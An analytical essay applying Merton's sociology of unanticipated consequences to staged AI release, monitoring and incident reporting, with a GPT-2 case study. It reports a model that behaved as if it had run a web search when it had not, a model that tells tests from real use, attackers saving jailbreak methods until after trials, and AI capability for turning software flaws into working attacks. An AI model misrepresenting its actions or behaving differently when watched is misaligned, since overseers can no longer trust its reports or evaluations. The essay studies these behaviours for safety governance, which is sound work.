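# What the sociology of unintended consequences predicts about staged AI deployment

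## Merton's account of unanticipated consequences, and what staged release means

People and organisations act for a purpose, but their actions often have results they did not foresee. Philosophers and economists have written about such results since at least the eighteenth century. Much of the modern sociology starts from *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, a 1936 paper by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. Earlier writers had often attributed unforeseen results to fate or Providence, which left no causes to investigate. Merton named five causes: ignorance, error, concern with an immediate interest, basic values, and public predictions that change the behaviour they predict.

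Companies that develop AI models face the same difficulty, because they only partly know what their models can do and can only guess how people will use them. To limit the damage, they release models in stages, monitor what the models do and how people use them, and report incidents. How much any of these practices can help depends on why a bad result went unforeseen, and Merton's list sets out reasons why this happens.

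### What counts as an unanticipated consequence

Merton defined purposive action as action that aims at a goal and involves a choice between alternatives. This excludes reflexes but little else. The goal can be vague, as it usually is when people act from habit, and the actor need not be rational. Merton also distinguished rationality from success, since a person can choose the means best supported by the evidence and still fail, or act on an unfounded hunch and succeed.

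Merton defined the consequences of an action, strictly speaking, as whatever would not have happened without it. He added that in practice results come from the interplay of the action and its circumstances, which makes the strict definition hard to apply. He also did not equate unforeseen consequences with bad ones, since people can fail to anticipate results they welcome.

Merton gave two warnings about method. The first is that an investigator has to work out afresh in every case how much of an outcome an action caused. He asked, without answering, how far Prohibition caused the spread of organised crime in the United States and how much of the then-recent rise in American production came from government measures. The second is that people who get a result they never wanted may claim afterwards that they wanted it all along, like the rider who fell off his horse and said he was simply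 dismounting.

Purpose is somewhat easier to establish for organisations, because formal action usually comes with an explicit statement of goals and procedures. Merton noted that such statements are not always true. His final test was whether the action, the situation, the stated purpose and the observer's general knowledge of the actor make sense together. This is a fairly weak test that a clever apologist could probably pass. Still, Merton's warnings mean that anyone who calls a result "unanticipated" has to show both that the action produced it and what the actor expected at the time.

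### The five factors

Ignorance is the most obvious limit on foresight. Merton pointed out that in human affairs the same act can have a range of results. An observer may know the range, and even the probability of each result, but still be unable to say which will follow this time. Predictions can only be based on past cases, which are never quite like the present one.

Merton tentatively separated ignorance from chance. An actor is ignorant when they lack knowledge that someone could conceivably obtain. Chance covers results that arise from so many interacting circumstances that even a rough prediction would take exact knowledge of more details than anyone could conceivably find out. More research can therefore remedy ignorance, but it does little about chance.

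People often act without learning more first, partly because the situation is urgent, or seems to be, so they rely on opinion and estimate. Learning also takes time and energy that they need for other things, and Merton remarked that an economy made up of social engineers would be no more practicable than one made up of laundrymen. He cited Hamlet to show that waiting until all uncertainty has gone can mean never acting.

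Merton scorned one common use of ignorance as an explanation. After a failure, people say that "if we had known enough" we would have seen it coming. Because "enough" here means "enough to foresee it", the statement is true of every failure and so doesn't explain any of them. A useful explanation would identify the missing fact and whether anyone could have learned it beforehand.

Error can occur in judging the present situation, in inferring what will follow from it, in choosing what to do, or in doing it. Merton was most interested in errors of habit. When a procedure works, people repeat it until they stop thinking about it, so they fail to notice when the conditions that made it work have changed. This error is hard to avoid because habits usually succeed. Error also includes attending to only part of the situation, whether from carelessness, wishful thinking, or an obsessive refusal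 to look.

Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest", or immediate interest for short, describes an actor so concerned with a near-term result that they don't consider further ones. He saw that wanting something badly gives a person reason to study carefully how to get it, but also produces bias, which distorts the calculation or prevents it. An act can then be a rational way to reach its own goal and still damage other things the person values. One of his examples was couples who limit births for economic reasons, without considering the effects on the size and make-up of families or on population growth. The unconsidered results can also be good. Merton included Adam Smith's investor, who seeks only a profit but raises the revenue of the whole society.

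Acting on basic values is similar to acting on an immediate interest, except that a person with an immediate interest still considers the near consequences, while a person moved by basic values feels that the action is required and does not weigh its further results at all. Merton's example came from *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, by the German sociologist Max Weber. In Weber's account, ascetic Protestants worked hard and consumed little because their faith demanded it. This made them rich, and their wealth then weakened their asceticism. Historians still argue over whether Weber was right about Protestants, but Merton drew a more general pattern from him, which is that people who act on a value can set off changes that lead them to give it up.

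The last factor exists only where the things predicted can hear the prediction. Halley's comet does not change its orbit because an astronomer has forecast its return. Karl Marx, on the other hand, forecast that wealth would become steadily more concentrated and the masses steadily more miserable, and workers heard him. Socialist preaching, in Merton's telling, made them aware of how weak each of them was when bargaining alone. They formed unions and bargained together, and this slowed the very developments that Marx had predicted. Every forecast assumes that other things stay equal, and a published forecast is itself a new "other thing". A forecast that fails in this way is a self-defeating prediction. (Merton later made its opposite famous as the self-fulfilling prophecy, and Herbert Simon and others worked out formally when a forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and still be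 right.)

The Marx example is less secure than it looks, because British workers had organised unions well before Marx and Friedrich Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848. Merton claimed only that the spread of labour organisation was one consequence of socialist preaching, which is plausible. How much of that spread was due to Marx's forecast is a question of attribution, which Merton had said must be settled case by case. The same doubt will apply to any claim that a warning prevented the harm it described.

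Merton did not think any one of the five factors was enough to explain a concrete case. They overlap, and one can lead to another. For example, a manager in a hurry (immediate interest) may leave a question unasked (ignorance) and fall back on last year's procedure (error). The list is much more useful for raising questions about a case than for classifying it.

### Unintended is not the same as unanticipated

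Most writers now say "unintended consequences" where Merton wrote "unanticipated". In a 2015 article, the social scientist Frank de Zwart reported about 110,000 Google Scholar results for the first phrase and 15,100 for the second. He argued that the switch had hidden the difference between the two. An unanticipated consequence is always unintended, since nobody can aim at what they do not foresee, but an unintended consequence can be anticipated. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug foresees its side effects and doesn't want them, but accepts them for the sake of the cure.

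Merton was partly to blame for the confusion between "unanticipated" and "unintended" consequences. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, his most widely read book, he used the two words interchangeably, and generations of sociologists copied him.

Whether an actor foresaw a bad result matters for judging responsibility. Merton's factors offer possible reasons why an actor failed to foresee it, but they don't explain why an actor who did foresee it went ahead anyway. De Zwart gives two examples of results that were foreseen. Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who studied how China's one-child policy came about, found that officials had expected it to skew the sex ratio at birth and had kept the subject out of public debate. Yet scholars often describe the imbalance, which official statistics put at 118 boys born for every 100 girls in 2010, as an unintended consequence, as though the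 government hadn't seen it coming. Research by Daniel Ellsberg, the former defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, showed that advisers had told American presidents in detail what was likely to happen in Vietnam, although many Americans believed their presidents had stumbled into the war one small step at a time.

De Zwart also noticed that confusing unintended consequences with unanticipated ones benefits both analysts, who get credit for uncovering what nobody saw, and rulers, who would rather look naive than ruthless. But people are not automatically to blame for a harm they foresaw and did not intend, since they may have judged the alternative to be worse. Moral philosophers have long debated when a person may knowingly cause a harm they do not aim at, under the name of double effect.

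The philosopher Jon Elster draws the line elsewhere. In a textbook chapter called *Unintended Consequences*, he does not count foreseeable side effects as unintended consequences and keeps the term for results that were also unforeseen. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since both writers separate what an actor foresaw from what the actor did not. It is harder to establish what an actor foresaw. After a disaster, one can usually find someone who gave a warning, but the existence of a memo does not show that the person who made the decision read or believed it. Ellsberg's case is strong because he could show that the warnings had reached the presidents.

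### Later additions to the list

Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, reviewed what later sociologists did with Merton's five factors. Some accepted the list, some extended it or absorbed it into their own schemes, and others changed its subject or replaced it with another author's. They seldom referred to one another's changes, so their refinements never built on each other. Mica's own version lists complexity alongside ignorance as a source of surprise. Complexity here is roughly Merton's "chance", treated as a separate factor. Elster thinks one can compile a catalogue of mechanisms but hardly a general theory. Two additions to the catalogue matter here.

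The French sociologist Raymond Boudon shifted the focus from single actors to the combined effects of many. Favre (1980), in *Nécessaire mais non suffisante*, summarises Boudon's "perverse effect" as an unintended and unforeseen effect that arises when many individual behaviours add up. The standard illustration is a bank run, in which each depositor who hears a rumour sensibly withdraws their money, and together they ruin a bank that might have survived. Merton's factors mostly concern what an individual actor did not know or did not examine, whereas in Boudon's cases every actor may have judged their own position correctly. More foresight by any one of them would change little, because a depositor who sees the collapse coming has even more reason to withdraw early. Favre concluded, as in his title, that this approach is necessary but not sufficient.

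The other addition is goal displacement, one of several mechanisms that the American sociologist Sam Sieber described in a 1981 book on social programmes that produce the reverse of what they promise. An organisation drifts from its original goal to a different end, often its own convenience or a number meant only to stand in for the goal. The criminologist Grabosky, in *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention*, draws on Sieber's work and finds the same danger in policing and welfare. A specialised agency's narrow aims can dilute or displace a programme's purpose, and he expects the risk to grow with the number of agencies involved. He adds that people with a stake in a programme tend to notice the favourable evidence and play down the rest. Goal displacement is slower than immediate interest. It can happen without anyone being in a hurry, and the people involved may sincerely believe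 they are still pursuing the original aim.

### "It will backfire" as a stock argument

Opponents of reform can use a catalogue of the ways good intentions go wrong as a source of arguments. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Hirschman (1988) traced three arguments they have used since the French Revolution. They say a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim (perversity), change nothing that matters (futility), or endanger something valuable that already exists (jeopardy). Hirschman focused on perversity and thought its appeal was easy to understand. Openly opposing help for the poor is unpopular, so critics endorse the aim and then claim that the help will produce more poverty.

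Critics of poor relief made much the same argument 150 years apart. In 1833 the English writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the Poor Laws the "arch-creator of distress". In 1984 the American author Charles Murray wrote of the welfare state: "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead." Parliament had acted on the argument in 1834, with a Poor Law that made relief so unpleasant that nobody would seek it who could avoid it. This precaution against one bad consequence brought others, and the misery of the workhouses discredited the perversity argument in England for a long time.

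Hirschman accepted that policies sometimes backfire, but he thought they do so much less often than people say. He argued that some side effects are welcome and attract little notice because nobody has to deal with them. Other policies have hardly any side effects; for example, people do not blind themselves to collect a disability benefit. Most often, he thought, a side effect cancels only part of the gain. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but he considered it quite unlikely that they raise the total number of deaths. He also held that when policymakers proceed by repeated small steps, they use yesterday's experience in today's decisions, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a tendency to backfire.

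De Zwart replied to that last point that those in charge may notice a perverse effect, or even expect it, and still not correct it. Learning from small steps requires somebody who wants to learn and has the power to change course.

Writing later in The American Prospect, Hirschman urged reformers to use one of their own stock arguments sparingly. This is the claim that a looming disaster requires immediate action whatever the consequences, which he objected to because it serves to dismiss any worry about perverse effects. The argument closely resembles Merton's immediate interest.

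Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, argues for testing each claim instead of relying on slogans. He writes about nudges, which are policies that steer people while leaving them free to choose. He is one of the best-known advocates of nudging and so has a stake in the matter, but he concedes that some nudges do nothing and a few make things worse. One alleged case of perversity concerns American pension plans that enrol workers automatically. Two legal scholars, Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes, argued that a default contribution of 3 per cent can draw in more savers and still reduce total savings, because people who would have chosen a higher rate stay at the default. Whether or not they are right about pensions, their argument has the form a perversity claim should have, because it identifies the people affected, the step at which their behaviour changes, and the number that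 would settle the question.

Sunstein contrasts this with the popular charge that modest reforms drain support from ambitious ones. He finds the evidence for that charge very thin. Modest reforms might drain support, but they might equally prepare the way for ambitious ones or have no effect, and nobody can observe what would have happened in a country without the modest reform.

Even a well-run test can show that a programme did harm without showing why. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, a programme near Boston, gave boys at risk of delinquency tutoring, recreation, health care and counselling. Participants and administrators praised it. When Joan McCord followed up the boys decades later and compared them with a control group, those who had received help were more likely to have offended and did worse on mortality, alcoholism and mental illness. So perverse effects are real, and a control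 group can reveal one that everybody involved had missed. But Grabosky reports that McCord could only suggest explanations, such as that the boys came to depend on the help or felt resentful when it stopped. Claims based on a single case without a control group should be more modest still. At a minimum, each link between the action and the result should have its own evidence, and somebody should have looked for other explanations.

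### Staged release, monitoring and incident reporting

The phrase "staged release" has changed meaning since it entered AI policy. OpenAI used it in 2019 to describe how it published GPT-2, a model that generates text, over nine months. The company released weaker versions first and the full model last, intending to use the time in between to notice problems. It published the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to generate text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and the developer cannot get them back.

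Many companies now keep their strongest models' weights private and let customers use the models through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. For these models, staged release has no precise definition, but it generally means that a company limits access at first and uses that period to find and fix problems. The company may admit only its own testers, or only users it has vetted, which is known as trusted access. It may cap how much each customer can use. It may also hold back fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further, or scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Scaffolding is hard to withhold because customers with API access can usually build their own. The last stage is general availability, when any customer may use the model.

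In the staged release of 2019, outsiders could freely study a weaker model, and the developer had to guess from their experience what a stronger one would do if the same people used it. Companies now give a few people access to the strong model itself and have to guess what everyone else will do with it. The current practice is easier to reverse, because a company can switch off access but can't recall weights it has released.

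Neither kind of staging does much more than delay release unless someone uses the interval to look for problems. Staging matters most when a model is a large advance and the other safeguards are weak. If the model is barely more capable than others already on the market, a slow start protects people from little. If the company already tests its models well, resists misuse and watches for it, a further stage may add only a little.

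Monitoring means watching how a model behaves and how people use it to detect harm. It can take place in testing, before any customer has access, or after release. Companies can use A/B tests before or after a launch, giving a random group of users the new version and comparing them with users of the old one. Random assignment partly addresses Merton's warning about attribution, since a difference between the groups probably comes from the new version. However, the test covers only the outcomes that the company chose to measure.

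Incident reporting starts later, after harm or a near miss, and means telling an authority, other developers or the public. The case for it is an old one in safety work. Grabosky observes that aviation and shipping built up their safety principles in response to accidents, which makes it much harder to repeat a disastrous course of action. But most organisations dwell on their successes and seldom publicise their mistakes, so the next planner starts without knowing what someone else had already learned.

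## What the account predicts for staging, monitoring and incident reporting

Staging, monitoring and incident reporting all produce information, so Merton's account predicts that they will help most when people fail to foresee a bad result because they lack information. They should help much less when the people in charge do not want to look, or look and go ahead anyway. Ignorance is the easiest factor to start with because it can be partly quantified.

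### Ignorance and the size of a trial

Suppose a harm affects each user of a model independently with probability p. All n users in a trial escape it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the harm appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the harm affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of producing any cases. Releasing the same model to 500 million people would harm about 5,000 of them. A trial would need about 300,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one case.

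The formula can also be used to find the highest rate of harm that is compatible with a trial in which no one was harmed. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives this limit at 95 per cent confidence, and for large n it is about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends it for samples of more than 30. If none of 10,000 users comes to harm, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 150,000 people among 500 million. The true number may also be zero, and the trial result is compatible with both.

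All this assumes that somebody notices every harm. If the company notices each one with probability d, the chance of seeing at least one case falls to 1 − (1 − pd)^n, and the limit after a clean trial rises to 3/(nd). When d is one in ten, the same clean trial with 10,000 users is consistent with up to 1.5 million people being harmed. *Missing data as data* uses burglary reports as an example. If 99 per cent of a city's residents respond and none of them reports a burglary, burglary is probably rare, but the same result from 10 per cent of residents is much weaker evidence.

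*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting rare failures from a small trial. The method estimates each request's probability of producing a bad answer, even if it has not produced one yet, because a few requests often account for most of the risk. It then measures how fast the highest probabilities rise as the sample grows, and extends the trend. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer can therefore foresee some failures, but the method assumes that later requests resemble those in the trial. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in requests, while going from 10,000 users to 500 million is a 50,000-fold increase in the number of users alone.

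A company can also choose better testers. In the formulas above, users come across harms by chance, whereas skilled testers try to cause them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers an attack method that succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model and one time in ten against an acceptable one. A single failed attempt then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary test prompts to get the same evidence if the harm to be ruled out occurs once in 1,000 prompts. The success rates are invented for illustration, and nobody knows them for real attacks on a new model. Still, the calculation favours a small stage of vetted experts over a somewhat larger stage of ordinary customers, at least for harms that the experts think of trying. Ordinary testing works well for common harms. In Kaur's calculations,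 458 prompts without a harm are enough to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent.

### Harms that small trials miss at any sample size

A trial has to last longer than the harm takes to develop. If a model gradually weakens its users' skills and the effect takes six months to show, a six-week trial will miss it, however many users it has. That is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who see a "zero events" result to ask how long the researchers followed the patients, how many patients there were, and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

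Other harms appear only when many people use the model. Suppose a model writes excellent job applications. The first 10,000 users get more interviews, and an A/B test would record a clear benefit. Once every applicant uses the model, employers can no longer tell good candidates from bad ones by their applications, and everyone is worse off, including people who never used it. The test would have overstated even the early gains, because users with the model took some of their interviews from the comparison group. This is an example of Boudon's perverse effect. It can't occur in a small stage, so the company would have to predict it from theory or detect it after wider release.

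Monitoring after release is more likely to catch rare and slow harms because it covers more people for longer, but it finds them only after they have hurt someone. Once everybody has the model, there is also no comparison group, so an increase in a common problem such as insomnia is hard to attribute to the model. Keeping a small group on the old version for some months would help, if customers accepted it.

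In practice monitoring is often much weaker than this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the American drug regulator, the FDA, had a plan for surveillance after release. This is discouraging because medicine has unusually strict safety rules. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that the field still has no validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release.

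Pooled incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single company could see, for instance when five developers each receive one complaint about the same problem. Interpreting the number of reports also requires knowing how many people used the systems. If 10 million users produce 100 reports one year and 40 million produce 200 the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* therefore recommends estimating exposure separately from harm. This is hard with existing databases because, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out, they mostly hold events that made the news. Such events can be counted by type and severity, but they reveal little about how often a model causes problems for ordinary users. Under-reporting further reduces the share of incidents that the databases capture.

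### Error survives a trial that shares it

A trial corrects a mistake only if it measures something other than what misled the designers. Suppose a company believes that shorter answers will save nurses time without harming patients, and tunes a model to give them. It runs an A/B test that records only how long the nurses take. The test will confirm the belief even if the short answers leave out warnings about dangerous doses. Doubling the number of nurses would make the time estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't show whether patients were harmed.

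Kaur draws a comparison with drug trials, where researchers often measure a stand-in, such as blood pressure, for an outcome they care about, such as strokes. A stand-in supports a claim about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome among the people who will take the drug. Software engineers have a similar problem. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) notes that A/B tests and canary releases, which send a new version to a small share of users first, can trigger a reversal only with a meaningful measure of quality, which companies often lack.

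Merton's error of habit, the assumption that this time will be like last time, is harder to design out because that assumption can forecast fairly well. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often automated graders found a misbehaviour. They compared these forecasts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the main baseline was a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same. The simulation beat the naive forecast in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8. The naive forecast was therefore decent overall but usually worse than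 the simulation when rates changed substantially, which is when a company most needs a warning.

The simulation's worst miss involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They reported the miss and traced most of it to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

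A run of successes also seems more reassuring than it should. If one launch in twenty causes serious harm, a company has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten launches without any. At 95 per cent confidence, ten clean launches are compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in four. Yet after ten clean launches, few managers will want to pay for a longer eleventh trial, even though the eleventh model may be much more capable than the others. Staging is therefore likely to protect people less as it becomes routine.

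Open-ended monitoring should guard against error better than a trial with fixed measures, because customers complain about whatever bothers them. Incident reporting could do better still if outsiders decide what counts as harm, though this is not guaranteed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between how organisations define, monitor for and report incidents. A harm that fits no one's definition of an incident may go unrecorded even if many people see it.

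### When the reader of the evidence wants to go ahead

So far the argument has assumed that a company that finds a problem will act on it. Suppose a launch is worth $100 million to a company and nothing to anyone else, the feared harm would cost $1 billion, and the company would bear 5 per cent of that cost. Counting everyone's losses, the launch is a bad idea if the chance of harm exceeds 10 per cent. But the company would lose at most $50 million from the harm, so it would profit from launching whatever a trial found, even if the trial showed that the harm was certain.

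The company considers the further result and discounts it, so this is not quite Merton's immediate interest, in which the further result isn't considered at all. Discounting a result and failing to consider it are hard to tell apart from outside. They also tend to occur together, because a team with a launch date has little reason to order a study that could only cause trouble.

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) build a model with both features in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Developers in the model do not fully count the harm that falls on other people, and they expect that harm to be smaller than everyone else does. Limited trials are valuable when uncertainty is high and the developer can reverse a release, but without regulation developers do not choose the socially best amount of testing. A tax equal to the expected harm does not fix this, because the regulator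 cannot observe what each developer believes about the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that the regulator decide first whether to require a limited trial and then, after the trial, whether to allow wide release. The model does not prove that regulators do better in practice, because its regulator has no immediate interests of its own, while real regulators worry about elections and about losing an industry to another country.

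A company can achieve some of the same effect by writing down beforehand which result will stop a launch, provided it cannot easily change the rule. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI developers alter their safety policies, reports that one developer changed its response to high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Basic values are another reason that evidence fails to change decisions. Someone who believes that publishing AI models is a duty will publish them, and someone who believes that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones will see delay as the danger. Either may run a trial in good faith and interpret any result as support for their view. Values can also lead a company to withhold a useful model on principle without ever asking who went without it. One sign of this factor is that nobody involved can name a trial result that would change the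 decision.

Incident reporting has an advantage over trials and private monitoring against both factors, because it shows evidence to people who don't share the interest or the conviction. Those people still need the power to act on it. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) argues that rules of this kind depend on institutions that can detect harm, preserve evidence, notify those affected, and change or withdraw a system.

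### Announcing a stage changes what happens in it

A company that announces a trial tells people when it will be watching most closely. An attacker who has found a way round the safeguards has a reason to wait, because the company will probably fix any method it sees used during the trial, while an unused one may still work after general release. It is hard to know how often attackers wait, because an unused method leaves no record. If they do wait, a trial with few incidents will make misuse look rarer than it will be after release.

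The people who join a trial may also be unusual. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes volunteer bias in drug studies, where health-conscious people or those whose earlier treatment failed may be more likely to sign up. This is not strictly Merton's self-defeating prediction, because it concerns who takes part, but the announcement causes it and it distorts the evidence in a similar way. The bias can go in either direction, since enthusiasts may push a model much harder than ordinary customers would.

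The models may also react to being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from ordinary tests as tests, against 5.38 per cent of real conversations. This ability makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, although it does not prove that the model behaves differently when tested. When Williams and colleagues generated replies from real conversations, the model mostly did not label them as tests, which is a strong argument for testing on realistic material.

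When no disaster follows a warning, either the warning worked or the danger was never there, and the same doubt applies to Merton's Marx example. Published incident reports can mislead in a similar way. They prompt repairs and may give imitators ideas, and companies learn from them which admissions lead to bad headlines. A fall in reports could therefore mean less harm or less candour.

### When a longer stage is worth the delay

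A longer trial is not always better because, as Merton noted, foresight takes time and effort. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model would cause the harm described earlier, injuring 5,000 out of 500 million people. It can run a trial with 10,000 users, or spend four more weeks and reach 100,000. Assume that it notices every case and fixes the problem after the first. If the model does have the problem, the longer trial raises the chance of finding it from about 9.5 to 63 per cent. On average, the longer trial therefore prevents about 270 more injuries (0.1 × 0.54 × 5,000).

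The injuries prevented by the longer trial must be weighed against whatever good the model would have done in those four weeks. If wide release would prevent 50 comparable injuries a week, the delay allows 200 and is still worthwhile, but at 100 a week it allows 400 and is not. If the company notices only one case in ten, the longer trial prevents just 43 injuries, too few to justify the delay at either rate. The chance of detection depends on n multiplied by d, so noticing ten times as many harms raises it as much as recruiting ten times as many users, and may take no extra time.

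*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) gives a rule for making each stage as large as possible while keeping the chance of too much total harm within a set limit. If N users have the new version and δ is its average effect on each, Pr(Nδ ≤ −C) must be at most R, where C is the largest tolerable loss and R is the accepted risk of exceeding it. The rule avoids waiting longer than necessary given the data, but it controls only the harm that δ measures.

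The example also assumes that all 5,000 people would suffer if the trial missed the problem. If the company caught the problem through monitoring after release and withdrew the model once 500 people had suffered, the longer trial would prevent about 27 injuries instead of 270. On these numbers, the sceptics are right that staging adds little for a routine update, where the model is a small step and the other safeguards are good.

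The argument does not apply when the company publishes a model's weights, because the company cannot withdraw them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends restricted or staged release for such models when their risks are tolerable only with precautions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also favours widening access gradually before full release, so that developers can adjust safeguards while developers still have some control.

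The larger steps of 2026 weaken the sceptical case for other models too. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely different models were to turn a known software flaw into a working attack in a week. The estimate rose from 12 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 14 per cent for Opus 4.6 and then to 26 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview, all models from the AI company Anthropic. These numbers are rough, because a language model playing five security experts produced them from test results, but the jump to 26 per cent is too large for a routine update. A large step also undermines the other safeguards, because developers tuned and checked them on weaker models. Williams and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what models can do. So the sceptics' two conditions, small steps and good safeguards, are likely to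 fail together.

Layers of protection can add less than expected when they share a flaw. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats staged release as one of several independent safeguards, any of which may stop what another lets through. If a trial and later monitoring each catch 60 per cent of harms independently, together they catch 84 per cent, but if both rely on the same faulty grader, they may still catch only 60 per cent.

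A stage can also be worth its delay even if the developer learns nothing from it. Landolt and colleagues model a race in which defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it, while attackers only need to find the flaw and exploit it. In their model, giving both sides a better AI system at the same time leads to more attacks and leaves defenders hardly better off, while giving it to defenders first cuts the frequency of attacks by almost a quarter. The best head start gets shorter as the losses from delay grow and longer as the jump in capability grows. For Mythos Preview, it was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. The direction of these effects is plausible, but the estimates are too sensitive to the number of flaws to serve as a timetable.

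### Predictions for the cases

Evidence could count against each of these expectations. If a small, short trial revealed a slow harm, the account of ignorance would need to be revised. If a company gave up a profitable launch because of its own trial, with no outside pressure or prior commitment, that would weaken the prediction for immediate interest. Because the factors overlap, a failure that fits one row of the table may fit another equally well.

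| Factor | Staged release | Monitoring | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Catches common, quick and noticeable harms; misses rare or slow ones and those that need many users | Catches rarer and slower harms, but only after they have hurt someone | Reveals patterns across companies if people report and somebody measures use |
| Error | Helps only if the trial measures something other than what misled the designers; weakens after repeated success | Fixed measures repeat the error; open-ended complaints may expose it | Corrects the error late, if outsiders help define harm |
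| Immediate interest | May find the problem but does not stop the launch unless someone else can | Prompts action mainly when the harm threatens the company itself | Works through outsiders with power to act; the company has reason to report little |
| Basic values | No trial result changes the decision | Staff read the results as support for what they already believe | Informs people who do not share the conviction; may slowly weaken it |
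| Public prediction | The announcement changes who takes part and how they behave | Works better when people and models cannot tell that someone is watching | Reports change later behaviour, so a fall in their number is ambiguous |

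## GPT-2 in 2019: a public warning and a nine-month release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model that could turn a few lines of text into several readable paragraphs, and said it would hold back the full version because people might misuse it. It released the full version nine months later and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The case bears directly on the last of Merton's factors, because anyone who might misuse, copy or prepare for the model could read the warning, but it is much less useful for judging whether staged release works.

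### What OpenAI warned of

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in text. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published only the smallest version, without the training data or training code. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped withholding it would limit how many did so and give the field time to discuss the problem.

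OpenAI did not say in its warning how much misuse it expected, or by when, so almost nothing that happened afterwards could have proved the warning wrong.

OpenAI had at least one purpose besides preventing misuse. Toby Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, the doctoral dissertation that became the fullest history of the episode. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane about generating fake news on a laptop in an airport and being startled by how good it had become. The employee also called the decision "a symbolic thing". AI was progressing quickly, and staff wanted researchers to get used to publishing cautiously before much more dangerous models arrived. They had also seen a blog post in which Google researchers listed long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system, and they wanted to raise the dangers first.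 We can therefore learn little from a lack of misuse about whether OpenAI succeeded in encouraging caution among researchers.

### Nine months of releases

OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November. It first called this "staged release" in May. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

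Four outside groups studied the larger versions before their public release. Researchers at the University of Oregon looked for biases, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect the model's text. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people how credible they found news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in November that the stories scored 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full one. The small difference between the last two scores made the company more inclined to release the full model. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that they could produce propaganda for all four causes.

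OpenAI itself monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse but nobody doing it. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. They concluded that the threat from unskilled users was less immediate than they had thought. However, they could not rule out work by criminal groups or states, which are much harder to observe, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

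### Other people build it

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. If any of them published its model, OpenAI's delay would no longer protect anyone.

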